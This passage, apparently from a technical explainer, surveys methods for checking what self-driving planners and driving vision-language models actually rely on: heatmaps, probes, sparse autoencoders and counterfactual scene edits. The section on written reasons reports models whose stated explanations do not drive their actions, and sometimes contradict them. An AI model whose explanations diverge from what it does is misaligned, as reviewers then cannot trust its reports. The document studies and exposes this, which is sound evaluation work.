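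Heatmaps are more trustworthy when a second method agrees with them. Motzkus and Bernhard found no measurable gradient from iPad's output to its rear camera. When they then removed the rear camera's input, the internal features they were tracking did not change. Together, these results are good evidence that iPad, as trained on NAVSIM data, does not use the view behind the car.

### Checking the heatmap itself

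A heatmap can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (a saliency map is a heatmap). In the first, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output end, and redrew the heatmap as they went. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its examples, and compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network. If a heatmap reflects what the network learned, it should change a great deal in both tests.

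Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a popular method that works from one of the network's last layers, passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce much sharper images, failed because their images stayed similar after the network's upper layers were randomized. The researchers compared such results to the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without any trained model. A crisp outline of a pedestrian in a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the pedestrian influenced the braking.

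Both tests are worth running on any heatmap method before relying on it, and the first needs no retraining. Passing them shows that the heatmap depends on the trained network, but not that a person looking at the heatmap would notice if the network was using the wrong cue.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation would reveal a spurious cue to somebody who did not know what it was, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted artificial cues in training images, such as a small text tag or a blurred background, and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues like blur that have no visible outline. Heatmaps also sometimes pointed to the planted cue in models that did not rely on it.

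These experiments used medical scans and photographs of dogs, but the difficulty probably carries over to driving. A model that slows down because of glare from a wet road, or because of the camera's exposure at dusk, would be using a cue spread over the whole image. Someone who already suspected the glare could test for it, but anyone else looking at the heatmaps would probably see parts of the road and the nearest car highlighted and conclude that the model was working properly.

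### Bins and kerbs that pass for cars

In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) searched for unsuspected cues without relying on a person to notice them. They used A2D2, Audi's driving dataset, and the deliberately simple task of deciding whether a picture contains a car. A standard image network got 97.5% of the test pictures right. The researchers treated this network as a black box, feeding it pictures and reading its answers without looking inside.

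They then trained a stand-in for the original network, called a BagNet, on the same task. A BagNet scores each small patch of the picture separately (here 17 by 17 pixels in a picture of 100 by 160) and averages the scores. Its heatmap therefore shows the calculation it performs, whereas most heatmaps are estimates made afterwards. The BagNet was almost as accurate as the original network, at 97.0%.

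A patch counted as a shortcut if its score for "car" was in the top 1% and the dataset's pixel labels showed no car in it. Many showed buildings, vegetation or rubbish at the roadside. One showed bins, and another a stretch of kerb. To test whether the original network had learned the same shortcuts, the researchers copied each patch into 198 positions in its own picture, one at a time. The network's rate of false "car" answers on these car-free pictures rose from 10% to 20%.

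Pasting anything into a picture creates artificial edges, so the researchers ran controls. Random car-free patches fooled the original network at about 12 of the 198 positions on average, and the shortcut patches did so considerably more often. Replacing each shortcut patch with its average colour reduced the number to about 8, and shuffling its pixels reduced it to about 5. Part of the rise from 10% to 20% therefore comes from pasting itself, but the content of the patches clearly matters too.

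The two networks shared only their task and training data, which suggests that both learned the same shortcuts from the data. The method needs pixel labels and can find only cues small enough to fit inside a patch, so it would miss a model's reliance on the layout of a street. Patches had almost no effect on the original network above street level and the most effect at the lower left, where oncoming cars usually appear. A network that finds and tracks individual cars might well be unaffected by a patch that affects this one. Still, Rosenzweig and colleagues searched for shortcuts automatically and then tested them on the network of interest, which a heatmap alone cannot do.

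### Probes: what the network has available

While heatmaps concern the input, a *probe* tests what information a network's internal signals contain. It is a small classifier that researchers train on those signals. If h is the list of numbers that one layer produces for an image, a linear probe calculates Wh + c and learns the weights W and the constant c from labelled examples. If the probe can tell whether a pedestrian is present in new images, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form. Researchers usually keep the probe this simple so that any success is due to the network and not to the probe.

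The probe can also learn shortcuts. If most of the pedestrians in its training images are on crossings, it may learn to recognise crossings instead of pedestrians. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, avoided this by generating sets of images in the CARLA simulator that were identical except for one thing, such as whether a pedestrian was there or which way the pedestrian was walking. They probed every layer of six small *vision-language models*, which take images and text as input and produce text. One of the six had extra training on driving.

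The presence of a pedestrian was almost perfectly readable at distances of 5 to 20 metres and less so at 30 to 50 metres. At 30 metres, a pedestrian fills only about 49 by 92 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 image. The pedestrian's walking direction was much harder to read. The direction a pedestrian is facing helps to show whether they are about to step into the road. At 5 metres, the image-processing part of the best models preserved some information about walking direction, but the language part did not make it usable. The model with driving training had broadly the same weaknesses as the others.

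Theodoridis and colleagues also compared the probes with the models' own answers and found two kinds of failure. In a *perceptual failure*, the probe cannot find the information either. This resembles the failure of a model that never learned to recognise a person in a wheelchair. In a *cognitive failure*, the probe finds the information but the model still answers wrongly. Such failures are a reason for caution about probes, because a network can contain information without using it. For example, a planner might represent the pedestrian accurately but brake only in response to the brake lights.

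To find out whether a network uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change that information. Theodoridis and colleagues took the direction a probe had learned, added it to or subtracted it from a model's internal signals, and asked the model to describe the image. In their examples, the person disappeared from the description, or one traffic barrel became two, while most of the description stayed accurate. The method did not work for changing which way a person was walking. The examples show that the models' descriptions depend on these signals, though a car's path could depend on different ones.

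The opposite test removes the information. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of robot-control models, trains probes to predict actions and then deletes the direction that each probe found. For a direction w of length 1, the edited signal is

h′ = h − (h · w)w

which leaves everything else in h as it was. If the robot's action changes, the network was using something along that direction. If the action stays the same, the network may have held the information without using it, or it may have a second copy that the edit did not reach.

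### Sparse autoencoders: features without a list

A probe can find only what its designer thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no such list. Individual units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The autoencoder learns a dictionary D of patterns and rewrites the network's signal x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ Dz, where most of the numbers in z are zero

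Researchers then look at the scenes in which a pattern, or *feature*, is most active and give it a name, such as "car ahead". The name is a person's interpretation of some examples, so it can be wrong.

Motzkus and Bernhard applied this to GTRS, which scores each possible path separately for avoiding collisions, making progress, obeying traffic lights and so on. They found a group of features that were active when a vehicle was close in front, and measured how much each score depended on them. The features affected the collision and progress scores, as they should, but also the traffic-light score. The researchers' explanation is that a vehicle close in front often means a junction or a red light, so GTRS partly bases its traffic-light score on the vehicle.

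This is very close to the brake-light problem at the crossing, and nobody had to suspect it in advance to find it. It also suggests that GTRS might fail at a red light with no car in front. Motzkus and Bernhard did not test that case, but when they switched off three other features that seemed harmful, the overall driving score rose from 0.50 to 0.59. The car became more cautious, with progress falling from 0.64 to 0.54 and the score for staying on the drivable area rising from 0.75 to 0.88. GTRS evidently uses these features, but a gain from general caution doesn't show what they represent. The traffic-light score was already 0.999, so this benchmark could hardly have revealed a traffic-light shortcut.

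In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on their own planner, SMTS, which uses a single front camera. Groups of features matched the route instruction (left, right or straight) with 98.3% accuracy. This accuracy is less impressive because SMTS feeds the instruction and the car's recent motion directly into the signal they studied. When the researchers mixed images, instructions and motion histories from different scenes, the instruction and motion history accounted for 67% of the variation in the features. The image, alone or in combination with the other inputs, accounted for about 33%.

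They then compared two measurements for each feature. One was how much the feature changed when they edited the image, for example by adding a stop sign or turning a green light red. The other was how much the planned braking changed when they strengthened the feature by hand. If a feature detected stop signs and caused braking, both should be large and positive. The two changes had the same direction in 61% of cases, compared with about half by chance. Their correlation was only 0.17, so a feature's response to the edit accounted for about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. The researchers describe the alignment as consistently positive, but it is very weak evidence for identifying a cue, because a feature that responds to stop signs could easily have no effect on braking.

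Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, studied driving world models, which predict how a scene will develop and plan a path through it. They scored the features of three models against 300 labelled scenes, and note that the combined score measures agreement with the labels, not causal relevance. One type of autoencoder reproduced the network's signal less accurately than another but matched the labels better.

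To test whether features affect driving, Tao and colleagues edited them in two simulated scenes where one of the models, SimWAM, had caused a collision. Strengthening part of a feature associated with the rear ends of cars made the self-driving car slow down and avoid a truck. Removing a feature associated with roads prevented the other collision. However, the researchers had searched for edits that would work in these scenes, and the edits were roughly 10 and 2.5 times the size of the original signal. Changes that large push a network far outside its normal operation, so they are weak evidence of what the features do in ordinary driving. A more informative test would set the feature to a value it takes in other real scenes and compare the effect with that of equally large edits to unrelated features.

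### Where written reasons come from

Some newer driving models write an explanation before they produce a path, for example that they are slowing for a pedestrian at the kerb. To train these models, developers need recordings with reasons attached. Almost nobody asks the driver at the time, so annotators add the reasons later from the video, as Honda's did.

*Explainable Object-Induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced BDD-OIA, a dataset of about 23,000 clips of busy traffic. Annotators marked which of four actions were possible and chose from 21 explanations, such as a red light or an obstacle in the lane. These labels describe what a sensible driver could do in the scene and why, which may differ from the recorded driver's reasons. Motional's nuReasoning (2026) is a more recent dataset of driving reasons.

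When NVIDIA's researchers made chain-of-causation labels for Alpamayo-R1, they required every cited cause to be visible before the driver's decision. Otherwise, a labeller who had watched the whole clip might explain braking by a pedestrian who appeared only later. But the labeller still knows what the driver did and looks for a cause that fits, so they can mistake a habit for a reaction to something in the scene.

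Language models now write many of these labels. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 driving scenes. They gave GPT-4.1 the images, a list of the objects and signals in the scene, and the path the human driver then took, and had it explain the logic behind that path. Human experts reviewed about 5,000 of the explanations and sent back only two. This suggests the explanations were sensible, but the reviewers knew no more about the driver's real reason than GPT-4.1 did.

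A model trained on such labels learns to write what an observer would consider a good reason for the action. It also learns to produce the car's path from the same recordings, but ordinary training doesn't force the path to depend on the stated reason.

### Does the stated reason drive the action?

Song and colleagues trained several versions of a vision-language model on DriveMind, some without the images, the written reasons, or the text describing the car's state, past positions and route. During testing, they also swapped part of the full version's input or reasoning. The scores below are for three seconds of closed-loop driving in which other road users follow their recorded paths.

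| Version | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Full version: images, car data and written reason | 92.4 |
| No written reason | 92.6 |
| No written reason and no images | 92.5 |
| Full version, decision in the reason swapped for an incompatible one | 92.2 |
| Full version, images swapped for a contradictory scene | 92.3 |
| Images and written reason, no car data | 79.2 |

The written reason and the images made almost no difference to the score. Only removing the data on the car's state, history and route lowered it substantially. Longer drives with reactive traffic might reveal weaknesses in the version without images, but they would not make the written reason any more relevant to the path.

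In another experiment, Song and colleagues kept the images unchanged but mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded history, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, the model wrote a correct reason for going one way but then planned a path the other way, so an engineer who read only the text would have found nothing wrong.

Attention, which measures how strongly a model draws on each earlier part of its input and text, would also have been misleading about how much the written reason mattered. Swapping the decision in the reason barely changed the driving, yet in the last layer of a closely related version, 19% of the attention during planning went to the reason and only 2% to the images.

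*CausalDriveBench* (2026) also reports that stated reasons had little effect on the path, in tests of two vision-language-action driving models, which produce text as well as a path. When the researchers inserted reasons that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene, the paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either its images or its motion history. Unlike in Song's experiments, the images did influence the path, so it isn't safe to assume that every model of this kind ignores them.

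Models can also produce explanations without relying on the images. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) presents DriveBench, which tested 12 vision-language models on questions about driving scenes. The researchers degraded the images and, in one setting, removed them. The models often still gave plausible answers, which they could construct from the wording of the question and general knowledge of traffic. For example, "Slow down, because there may be pedestrians near the crossing" is reasonable advice for almost any crossing. A tester can check whether an explanation describes a particular scene by blanking the image and seeing if the explanation changes.

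Training a model to reason can still change its decisions. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained five open vision-language models on accident videos, with and without a *counterfactual reasoning* step in which the model explains how the accident could have been avoided. The model then chose to stop, slow down or keep going. With the extra step, one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, was right in 46% of the cases that called for stopping, up from 22%, but its accuracy in cases where it should have kept going fell from 59% to 45%. Accuracy changed in the same directions for the other four models. On ordinary driving videos without accidents, versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the reasoning step chose to stop or slow down in 61% to 69% of cases, compared with 12% to 25% for versions without it.

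The reasoning step had made the models more cautious in general without making them better at spotting danger. Their heatmaps overlapped with the object that caused the accident about as little as before. Oh and Lee also masked objects in the video and recorded how often the decision changed. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the reasoning step, it changed in 52% of cases when they masked the cause of the accident, 55% when they masked an irrelevant object and 52% when they masked a piece of background. People who took the same test changed their decisions mostly when the cause was masked.

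If removing a piece of background changes a model's decision half the time, the model is so unstable that any special sensitivity to the true cause is hard to detect. One model, InternVL2-2B, was slightly more sensitive to the cause, changing its decision 45% of the time when the cause was removed and 40% of the time when irrelevant objects were. Even so, the results don't support the idea that the models' decisions depend on the causes they describe.

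These results are compatible with those of Song and colleagues. Training on written reasons can change a model's general habits, such as how readily it stops, but the reason it writes for a particular scene has little influence on what it does there. Most of the models in these tests have 7 billion parameters or fewer. Song and colleagues also found the same kind of contradiction in GPT-4o, which is much larger but had no special training for driving. Researchers can easily check whether a newer model behaves differently by swapping its reasons in the same way.

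### Turning a reading into a test

At the crossing, the planner could be braking for the brake lights even if all three methods point to the pedestrian. The heatmap may be bright on the pedestrian only because it outlines whatever has sharp edges. A probe that finds the pedestrian in the planner's internal signals shows only that the information is there. The written reason mentions the pedestrian, but an observer would write the same thing. Agreement among the methods does make the pedestrian a good candidate, and each interpretation suggests an experiment that could disprove it.

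| Reading | What it suggests | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The heatmap is bright on an object | The output may be sensitive to that part of the image | Change the object in an otherwise identical scene and measure the change in the path |
| A patch without a car scores highly for "car" | The patch may be a shortcut | Paste it elsewhere, alongside random and shuffled patches |
| A probe detects an object | The network has the information | Remove the probe's direction and see whether the path changes |
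| A sparse feature affects a score | The feature may carry a cue for that score | Set it to a value from another real scene, and do the same with unrelated features |
| The written reason names an object | An observer would find that reason plausible | Swap the reason and keep the scene, then change the object and let the model write a new reason |

Negative results need confirming as much as positive ones. A heatmap can be blank because the output has reached its limit, and a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. An engineer who wants to rule out brake lights as a cue should therefore switch them off in the scene and check whether the self-driving car still stops for the pedestrian.

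## Changing one thing in the scene and watching the response

In an intervention test, engineers change one element of a scene, for example by switching off the brake lights, and leave the rest alone. If the car then no longer stops for the pedestrian, the planner was depending on the lights, even if its heatmap or written reason suggested otherwise. Engineers can test any other element this way if they can edit it without changing anything else and know how the car should respond.

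### From an edit to a measurement

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose one element of the scene, such as a pedestrian, a sign or the angle of the car itself.
2. Remove it, move it or replace it.
3. Hold everything else fixed, including the random seed if the model's output involves chance.
4. Run the model on both versions and measure how much its output changes.
5. Compare that change with the change that ought to occur.

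For a planner, the natural measurement is the distance between the two plans. If f(S) is the plan for scene S, and S∖i is the same scene without element i, the planner's *reliance* on i is

rᵢ = ‖f(S) − f(S∖i)‖

Researchers usually calculate a model's reliance on an object as the average distance between matching points in its plans with and without that object. Suppose that, with a pedestrian in the scene, the plan puts the car 8, 12 and 13 metres ahead after one, two and three seconds. Without the pedestrian, the figures are 10, 20 and 30 metres. The gaps are 2, 8 and 17 metres, so the reliance is their average, 9 metres. Both plans come from the same model, so the measure doesn't depend on what a human driver did in the original scene.

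The last step can reveal whether a planner responds to something that cannot matter or ignores something that does. Testing for only one of these errors is misleading, because a planner that ignores everything never makes the first. Guo and colleagues' CADET audit therefore uses two scores. The stability index is 1 minus the average change in the plan when a tester alters irrelevant objects. The response index is the share of cases where the plan moves in the right direction when a tester alters a relevant object. In one simulated test, hiding the most influential objects raised the stability index from 0.46 to 0.97 but lowered the response index from 0.69 to 0.17.

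### When one cause hides another

Four versions of the crossing scene are enough to tell apart the likely explanations for a stop. Suppose the car in front has cleared the crossing and is far enough ahead that its braking is no reason to stop there.

| What the planner stops for | Both present | Pedestrian only | Brake lights only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian | Stops | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |
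| The brake lights | Stops | Drives on | Stops | Drives on |
| Either one | Stops | Stops | Stops | Drives on |
| The crossing's paint | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |

Only a planner that matches the top row is correct. Removing one element at a time has the same limitation as occlusion, because it can't distinguish a planner that stops for either cue from one that stops for the paint. The fourth scene, with both removed, can distinguish them.

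The same thing can happen when both causes are legitimate. In *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026) describe a car waiting to turn left at a T-junction while two others approach. Removing either approaching car changes nothing, because the other still blocks the turn. To fix this, the researchers start with an empty road and add each vehicle on its own. Either vehicle alone makes the car wait, so the method correctly identifies both as relevant.

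Adding objects one at a time has the opposite weakness, since it misses causes that matter only in combination. An oncoming car in its own lane doesn't affect the plan on an otherwise empty road, but it becomes the reason to wait if a parked van blocks the self-driving car's lane. Both tests are therefore worth doing, as is removing pairs of objects where two causes seem likely. Testing every pair in a scene with 14 objects takes 91 runs, which is quick if the planner reads a list of objects but slow if a person has to check each edited image.

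### PlanT 2.0: high scores and odd reactions

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) applied edits like these to a planner of the same name in the CARLA simulator. Instead of camera images, the planner receives the true position, heading and type of each nearby object from the simulator, along with a simple road map, the route and the speed limit. The researchers could therefore move a vehicle by changing a few numbers, and could rule out mistaken perception as the cause of a bad plan.

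The planner learned to imitate PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert whose early braking misled other models, from about 500,000 driving samples. Anyone choosing a planner by its Bench2Drive score would have rated this one highly. It scored 92.4, compared with 97.0 for the expert and 86.8 for the best sensor-based model in the comparison. On Longest6 v2, a set of medium-length routes with simpler situations, it scored 74.7, slightly above the expert's 73. It did much worse on CARLA's long official validation routes, where its normalised score was 28.6 against the expert's 61.6.

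Its reactions to the edited scenes were much less impressive.

| Edit | Sensible response | PlanT 2.0's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Move roadworks from the car's lane to the opposite lane | Drive straight on | Swerves as if they were still in its lane |
| Remove the cones but leave the warning sign | Avoid the sign | Ignores the sign |
| Turn the waiting car 10 to 15 degrees, with traffic oncoming | Keep waiting | Sets off at normal speed |
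| Move the car to within 6 metres of a vehicle cutting in | Keep waiting | Drives at 36 km/h |

PlanT 2.0 reacts to the cones but not to the warning sign, much like the hypothetical cones-only model that scored 99.9%. Roadworks in CARLA vary so little that the cones alone were enough to predict the expert's swerve. The planner therefore never had to learn that the position of the roadworks matters, which would explain why it also swerves for roadworks in another lane.

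The rotation shortcut comes from how the expert drives in the training data. The expert, PDM-Lite, pulls out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is clear, and the dataset keeps only successful drives, so a car that had begun to turn out could always continue. PlanT 2.0 learned to treat the car's own angle as a sign that the road was clear. When the researchers rotated the car in four obstacle scenarios with oncoming traffic, the planned speed jumped at around 10 to 15 degrees in all four. This is causal confusion, because the angle results from the decision to overtake and does not show whether the road is clear now. On the road, the car would not reassess the traffic once it had started to pull out. The training had already included slightly shifted and rotated positions, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

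In the cutting-in scene, the planner slows more as it gets closer to the parked vehicle that is about to pull out, but within 6 metres it plans to drive on as if the vehicle were not there. CARLA times the vehicle's move by the speed of the approaching car, so braking early delays the move and leaves the planner facing a late cut-in, which never occurs in its training data. This result comes from a single scene in which the researchers varied the car's position, so it is weaker evidence than the rotation result.

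Another edit shows how avoiding one shortcut can create another. The researchers had left the car's speed out of the inputs because including it in early trials led to causal confusion and worse driving. The planner then appeared to infer the car's speed from the speed limit. When the researchers raised the limit from 50 to 120 km/h in a scene with a pedestrian crossing, the planner chose a longer braking distance and a stopping point closer to the pedestrian. A car already moving slowly might therefore stop braking, or even speed up, to match the learned pattern.

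Some failures in these tests seem to come from a missing ability rather than a wrong cue. When the researchers placed the car very close to the roadworks, the planner still planned a lane change to avoid them, but it was the usual gentle one, and the car would have hit them. The expert had nearly always changed lanes in the same way, and the planner had not learned a steeper path.

All this is good evidence that PlanT 2.0 learned shortcuts in planning, since it received exact information about objects. It doesn't show how often those shortcuts cause crashes. Gerstenecker and colleagues expect sensor-based models trained in CARLA to share most of these faults, because they come from the dataset and the expert. That seems likely, although a camera-based model could also learn visual shortcuts that PlanT 2.0 cannot, such as relying on the colour of the cones. Some of the faults may be specific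 to CARLA.

### How much change is just noise?

A plan can shift even when nothing in the scene has changed. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, measured this for PlanT 2.0 by giving it the same objects in a different order. Order should make no difference, but 1% of the resulting changes exceeded 2.0 metres per second in planned speed, and 1% exceeded 1.5 metres in average path position. They then removed objects one at a time in more than 80,000 simulated scenes and counted an object as relevant only if

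R = max(change in speed / 2.0, change in path / 1.5) > 1

The jump from a standstill to 36 km/h in the cutting-in scene is convincing against this noise floor, because a change of 10 metres per second is five times the threshold. But a one-metre shift in the path after an edit could be due to the order of the list alone.

The speed threshold is a compromise between missing real effects and raising false alarms. An object that slows the car by 1.5 metres per second counts as irrelevant, although a passenger would notice the difference. If each of 20 removals in a scene had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold by luck, about 18% of scenes would still contain at least one false alarm. Repeating the test with several orderings is an easy way to check a surprising result.

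Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also removed objects to test the planner's attention weights. On multi-lane straight roads with two relevant objects, the best attention method found fewer than half of the relevant objects, even at its most sensitive setting. It tended to pick the vehicle directly ahead, whether or not that vehicle was affecting the plan.

### Asking people who matters

It is harder to judge what a car should respond to in real traffic than in a clear case such as roadworks in another lane. In *Causal Agents*, an early large study of this problem, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked human labellers to decide which road users mattered in Waymo's public driving data. Five people viewed each 20-second segment and marked every road user that might influence the recording car. The researchers counted a road user as relevant if at least one person marked it. On average, only 13% qualified.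 Only one person marked 24% of these, so people often disagreed about the less obvious cases.

The researchers then deleted road users from the inputs of three types of model that predict the recording car's path from object tracks and a map. Each model produced six possible paths, and its error was the average distance between the path the car actually took and the closest of the six. When they deleted all the irrelevant road users, the average error of one model, MultiPath++, rose from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But counting rises and falls alike, the error in each scene changed by an average of 0.141 metres, or 38% of the original error. Across the models, this average change ranged from 25% to 38%.

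Removing people and vehicles that supposedly didn't matter reduced the model's error in 43% of scenes, which hid the effect in the overall average. These reductions are not reassuring, because the prediction still changed. Even when the researchers removed the relevant road users, the error fell in about 43% of scenes. Error is measured against the recorded path, which is a poor standard in that test because the driver took it with those road users present. Comparing the model's predictions before and after the removal avoids this problem.

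The headline figure needs a further qualification because deleting every irrelevant road user removes about 87% of the traffic, and such empty scenes may have been rare in training. The models could be reacting to an unfamiliar scene rather than to any particular vehicle. Roelofs and colleagues tested this by deleting only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones.

| Road users deleted | Average change in error (m) |
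|---|---|
| All the relevant ones | 0.145 |
| All the irrelevant ones | 0.131 |
| An equal number of irrelevant ones | 0.051 |

Deleting relevant road users had nearly three times the effect of deleting the same number of irrelevant ones. The models were therefore responding mostly to the right road users, and much of the 25% to 38% probably came from deleting so many at once. There were still serious failures in a few scenes, where the predicted path broke the rules of the road layout after the deletion. This suggests that the model had used other vehicles to work out where it could drive, even though it had a map.

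Randomly deleting stationary road users during training reduced the average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and the ordinary error from 0.900 to 0.819 metres for a version of MultiPath++ trained to predict the paths of all road users. The models are old, but the equal-number control is still worth copying in any test that removes several objects at once.

### Replacing the labellers with physics

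Labelling by hand is too slow for routine audits, so CADET estimates relevance from the physical situation. For each detected object, it calculates

ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω

where c is the detector's confidence, π is how far the object or its predicted motion overlaps the car's path, and τ is the urgency of a possible collision, which is zero for an object that isn't approaching. The last term, ω, gives more weight to vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. The result, ρ, is the object's relevance, from 0 to 1.

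CADET also removes each object and measures the planner's reliance on it, then divides by the largest reliance in the frame to get an influence I between 0 and 1. The basic score is

score = I × (1 − ρ)

A high CADET score means that the planner depends on an object that shouldn't matter physically. CADET flags an object if its score is above 0.5, and sets the score to zero if the object's relevance is 0.6 or more. A further factor, 1 + λσ, can raise the score of an object whose influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain.

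Guo and colleagues first tried this on simulated scenes, using a simple planner they had programmed to brake for mailboxes, and for billboards in sunny weather. The following scores come from their published averages, without the extra factor.

| Object | Influence | Relevance | I × (1 − ρ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | Flagged |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | Not flagged |
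| Vehicle in or entering the car's path | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.17 | Protected |

The billboard isn't flagged in this calculation because its influence is averaged over all weathers, and the planner brakes for it only in sunshine. Its score would be higher in sunny scenes. The protection rule makes no difference here because an object with a relevance of 0.6 can't score more than 0.4, which is below the 0.5 threshold. The rule matters only when the extra factor raises the score.

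On the simulated scenes, CADET found 89% of the shortcuts, and 95% of the objects it flagged were real shortcuts. Flagging objects by influence alone found 92% of the shortcuts, but only 34% of the objects it flagged were shortcuts, because a good planner also depends heavily on the car in front. However, the test strongly favours CADET. The simulated planner brakes for vehicles that are in its path or about to enter it, the planted shortcuts are nearly always stationary objects off to the side, and the relevance formula uses the same distinction. The benchmark therefore shows that the calculation works when the physical rule is right, but gives little evidence about whether the rule is right on a real street.

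A roadworks sign on the verge is stationary and outside the car's path, just like a mailbox, yet drivers should respond to it. The same is true of a pedestrian standing still at the kerb beside a crossing, outside the car's path. For that pedestrian, π and τ are both close to zero, and the extra weight for pedestrians doesn't help because it multiplies a value near zero. CADET could then flag a planner for stopping correctly.

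Dividing by the largest reliance in the frame also gives the most influential object an influence of 1, however small its effect. On a quiet road, that object might be a distant parked car that shifts the plan by a centimetre, and CADET would still flag it. Requiring the original shift to exceed a noise floor, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez do, would prevent this.

### What the SparseDrive audit found

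Guo and colleagues' audit of SparseDrive, mentioned earlier, covered 81 nuScenes frames containing 4,016 detected road users. Removing a relevant road user changed the plan by an average of 0.046, as a proportion of the plan's size, compared with 0.005 for an irrelevant one. More worryingly, removing the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the plan by an average of 0.048, about as much as removing a relevant one.

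That comparison is between a maximum and an average. Each frame contains about 50 road users, and the largest of many values will be well above their mean even if none of them is unusual. Suppose 40 are irrelevant and their influences follow an exponential distribution, a common model for quantities that are mostly small and occasionally large. If the mean influence is 0.005, the largest of the 40 would average about 0.021. The observed 0.048 is more than twice that, so SparseDrive may well depend too much on a few irrelevant road users. But a fair test would compare the most influential irrelevant road user with the most influential relevant one in the same frame.

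The method of removing road users adds some uncertainty. After detection, it sets the planner's internal description of each one to zero. A network that was never trained on these zeros may not process them as the absence of a road user, so part of the response could be to the zeros themselves.

CADET also includes a repair that hides the flagged road users from the planner and reruns it without retraining. On the simulated scenes, this raised the stability index from 0.46 to about 0.95. The gains on SparseDrive were much smaller.

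| Measure on SparseDrive | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Stability index | 0.887 | 0.896 |
| Average path error (m) | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Collision rate (%) | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Average influence of relevant road users | 0.047 | 0.033 |

The repair hides objects that the stability test would otherwise remove, so some increase in the stability index is almost automatic. The increase was small, while path error rose by 8% and the influence of relevant road users fell by about 30%. Guo and colleagues regard the change in path error as negligible, and open-loop error is a weak guide anyway. But a planner that responds less to relevant road users could be more dangerous, and only closed-loop tests could show whether the repair is worthwhile. For now, CADET looks more useful for finding suspicious cases than for fixing them automatically.

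### Editing a camera image

Removing an object from a photograph means deciding what to put in its place. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed that the simplest method, blacking out part of the picture, often changed a standard image network's answer even when the covered regions were unimportant. In one example, the network responded to the black squares themselves and labeled a picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle.

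Vision transformers, a type of network that divides an image into patches, offer a way round this. They can skip the patches a tester wants to remove, which keeps their answers much more stable. For driving, though, a missing patch isn't the same as an empty road, because a planner has good reason to slow down when part of a crossing is hidden but not when the crossing is visibly empty.

Most recent driving studies instead use *inpainting*, in which a generative model replaces an object with plausible background. *CrimEdit* (2025) reports that ordinary inpainting models often put random new objects in its place. Even a clean removal may leave the object's shadow or reflection. Tools trained on pairs of pictures with and without an object do better, because they learn to remove shadows and reflections too.

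In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) used inpainting to remove about 3,000 objects, one at a time, from 210 nuScenes scenes. They measured how each removal changed the path planned by NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1. Some results make sense. Removing a red traffic light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. Others are strange. In one scene, the most influential object was one the detector had labelled a tennis racket. In another, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked as more influential than one who was stepping into the car's path.

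These oddities could be shortcuts, but there are other explanations. The rankings were unstable. Across three runs with different random seeds, only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank, and about 40% of those in the top three stayed there. Randomly ranking the roughly 14 objects in a scene would preserve an exact rank about 0.5% of the time, so the rankings do contain information, but one surprising object in one scene is weak evidence. The researchers had also blanked every camera except the front one and supplied a single still image, so every test ran under unusual conditions.

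The size of the edit may matter as well. The most influential object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, while the second most influential covered 13,932. Nearby vehicles look larger and deserve more attention, which could explain much of this difference, but the inpainting model also has to generate more of the image when a larger object is removed. A simple control is to inpaint an equally large area that contains no object, such as empty road or a blank wall. If that changes the path just as much, the driving model is probably responding to the editing.

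Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited scenes more carefully in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. Five people rated the output of three removal tools for realism, completeness and damage to the rest of the picture. ObjectClear, which also removes shadows, reflections and glare, averaged 4.61 out of 5, while the other two averaged 3.65 and 3.40. The researchers tracked each object through every frame and camera in which it appeared, and discarded edits that left a clue behind, such as the red glow of a removed vehicle's tail lights. They used the same seeds and other inputs for both versions of a scene. For scale, they also measured how far each model's path moved when they blanked its cameras, which was about 3.3 metres for Alpamayo-1.5.

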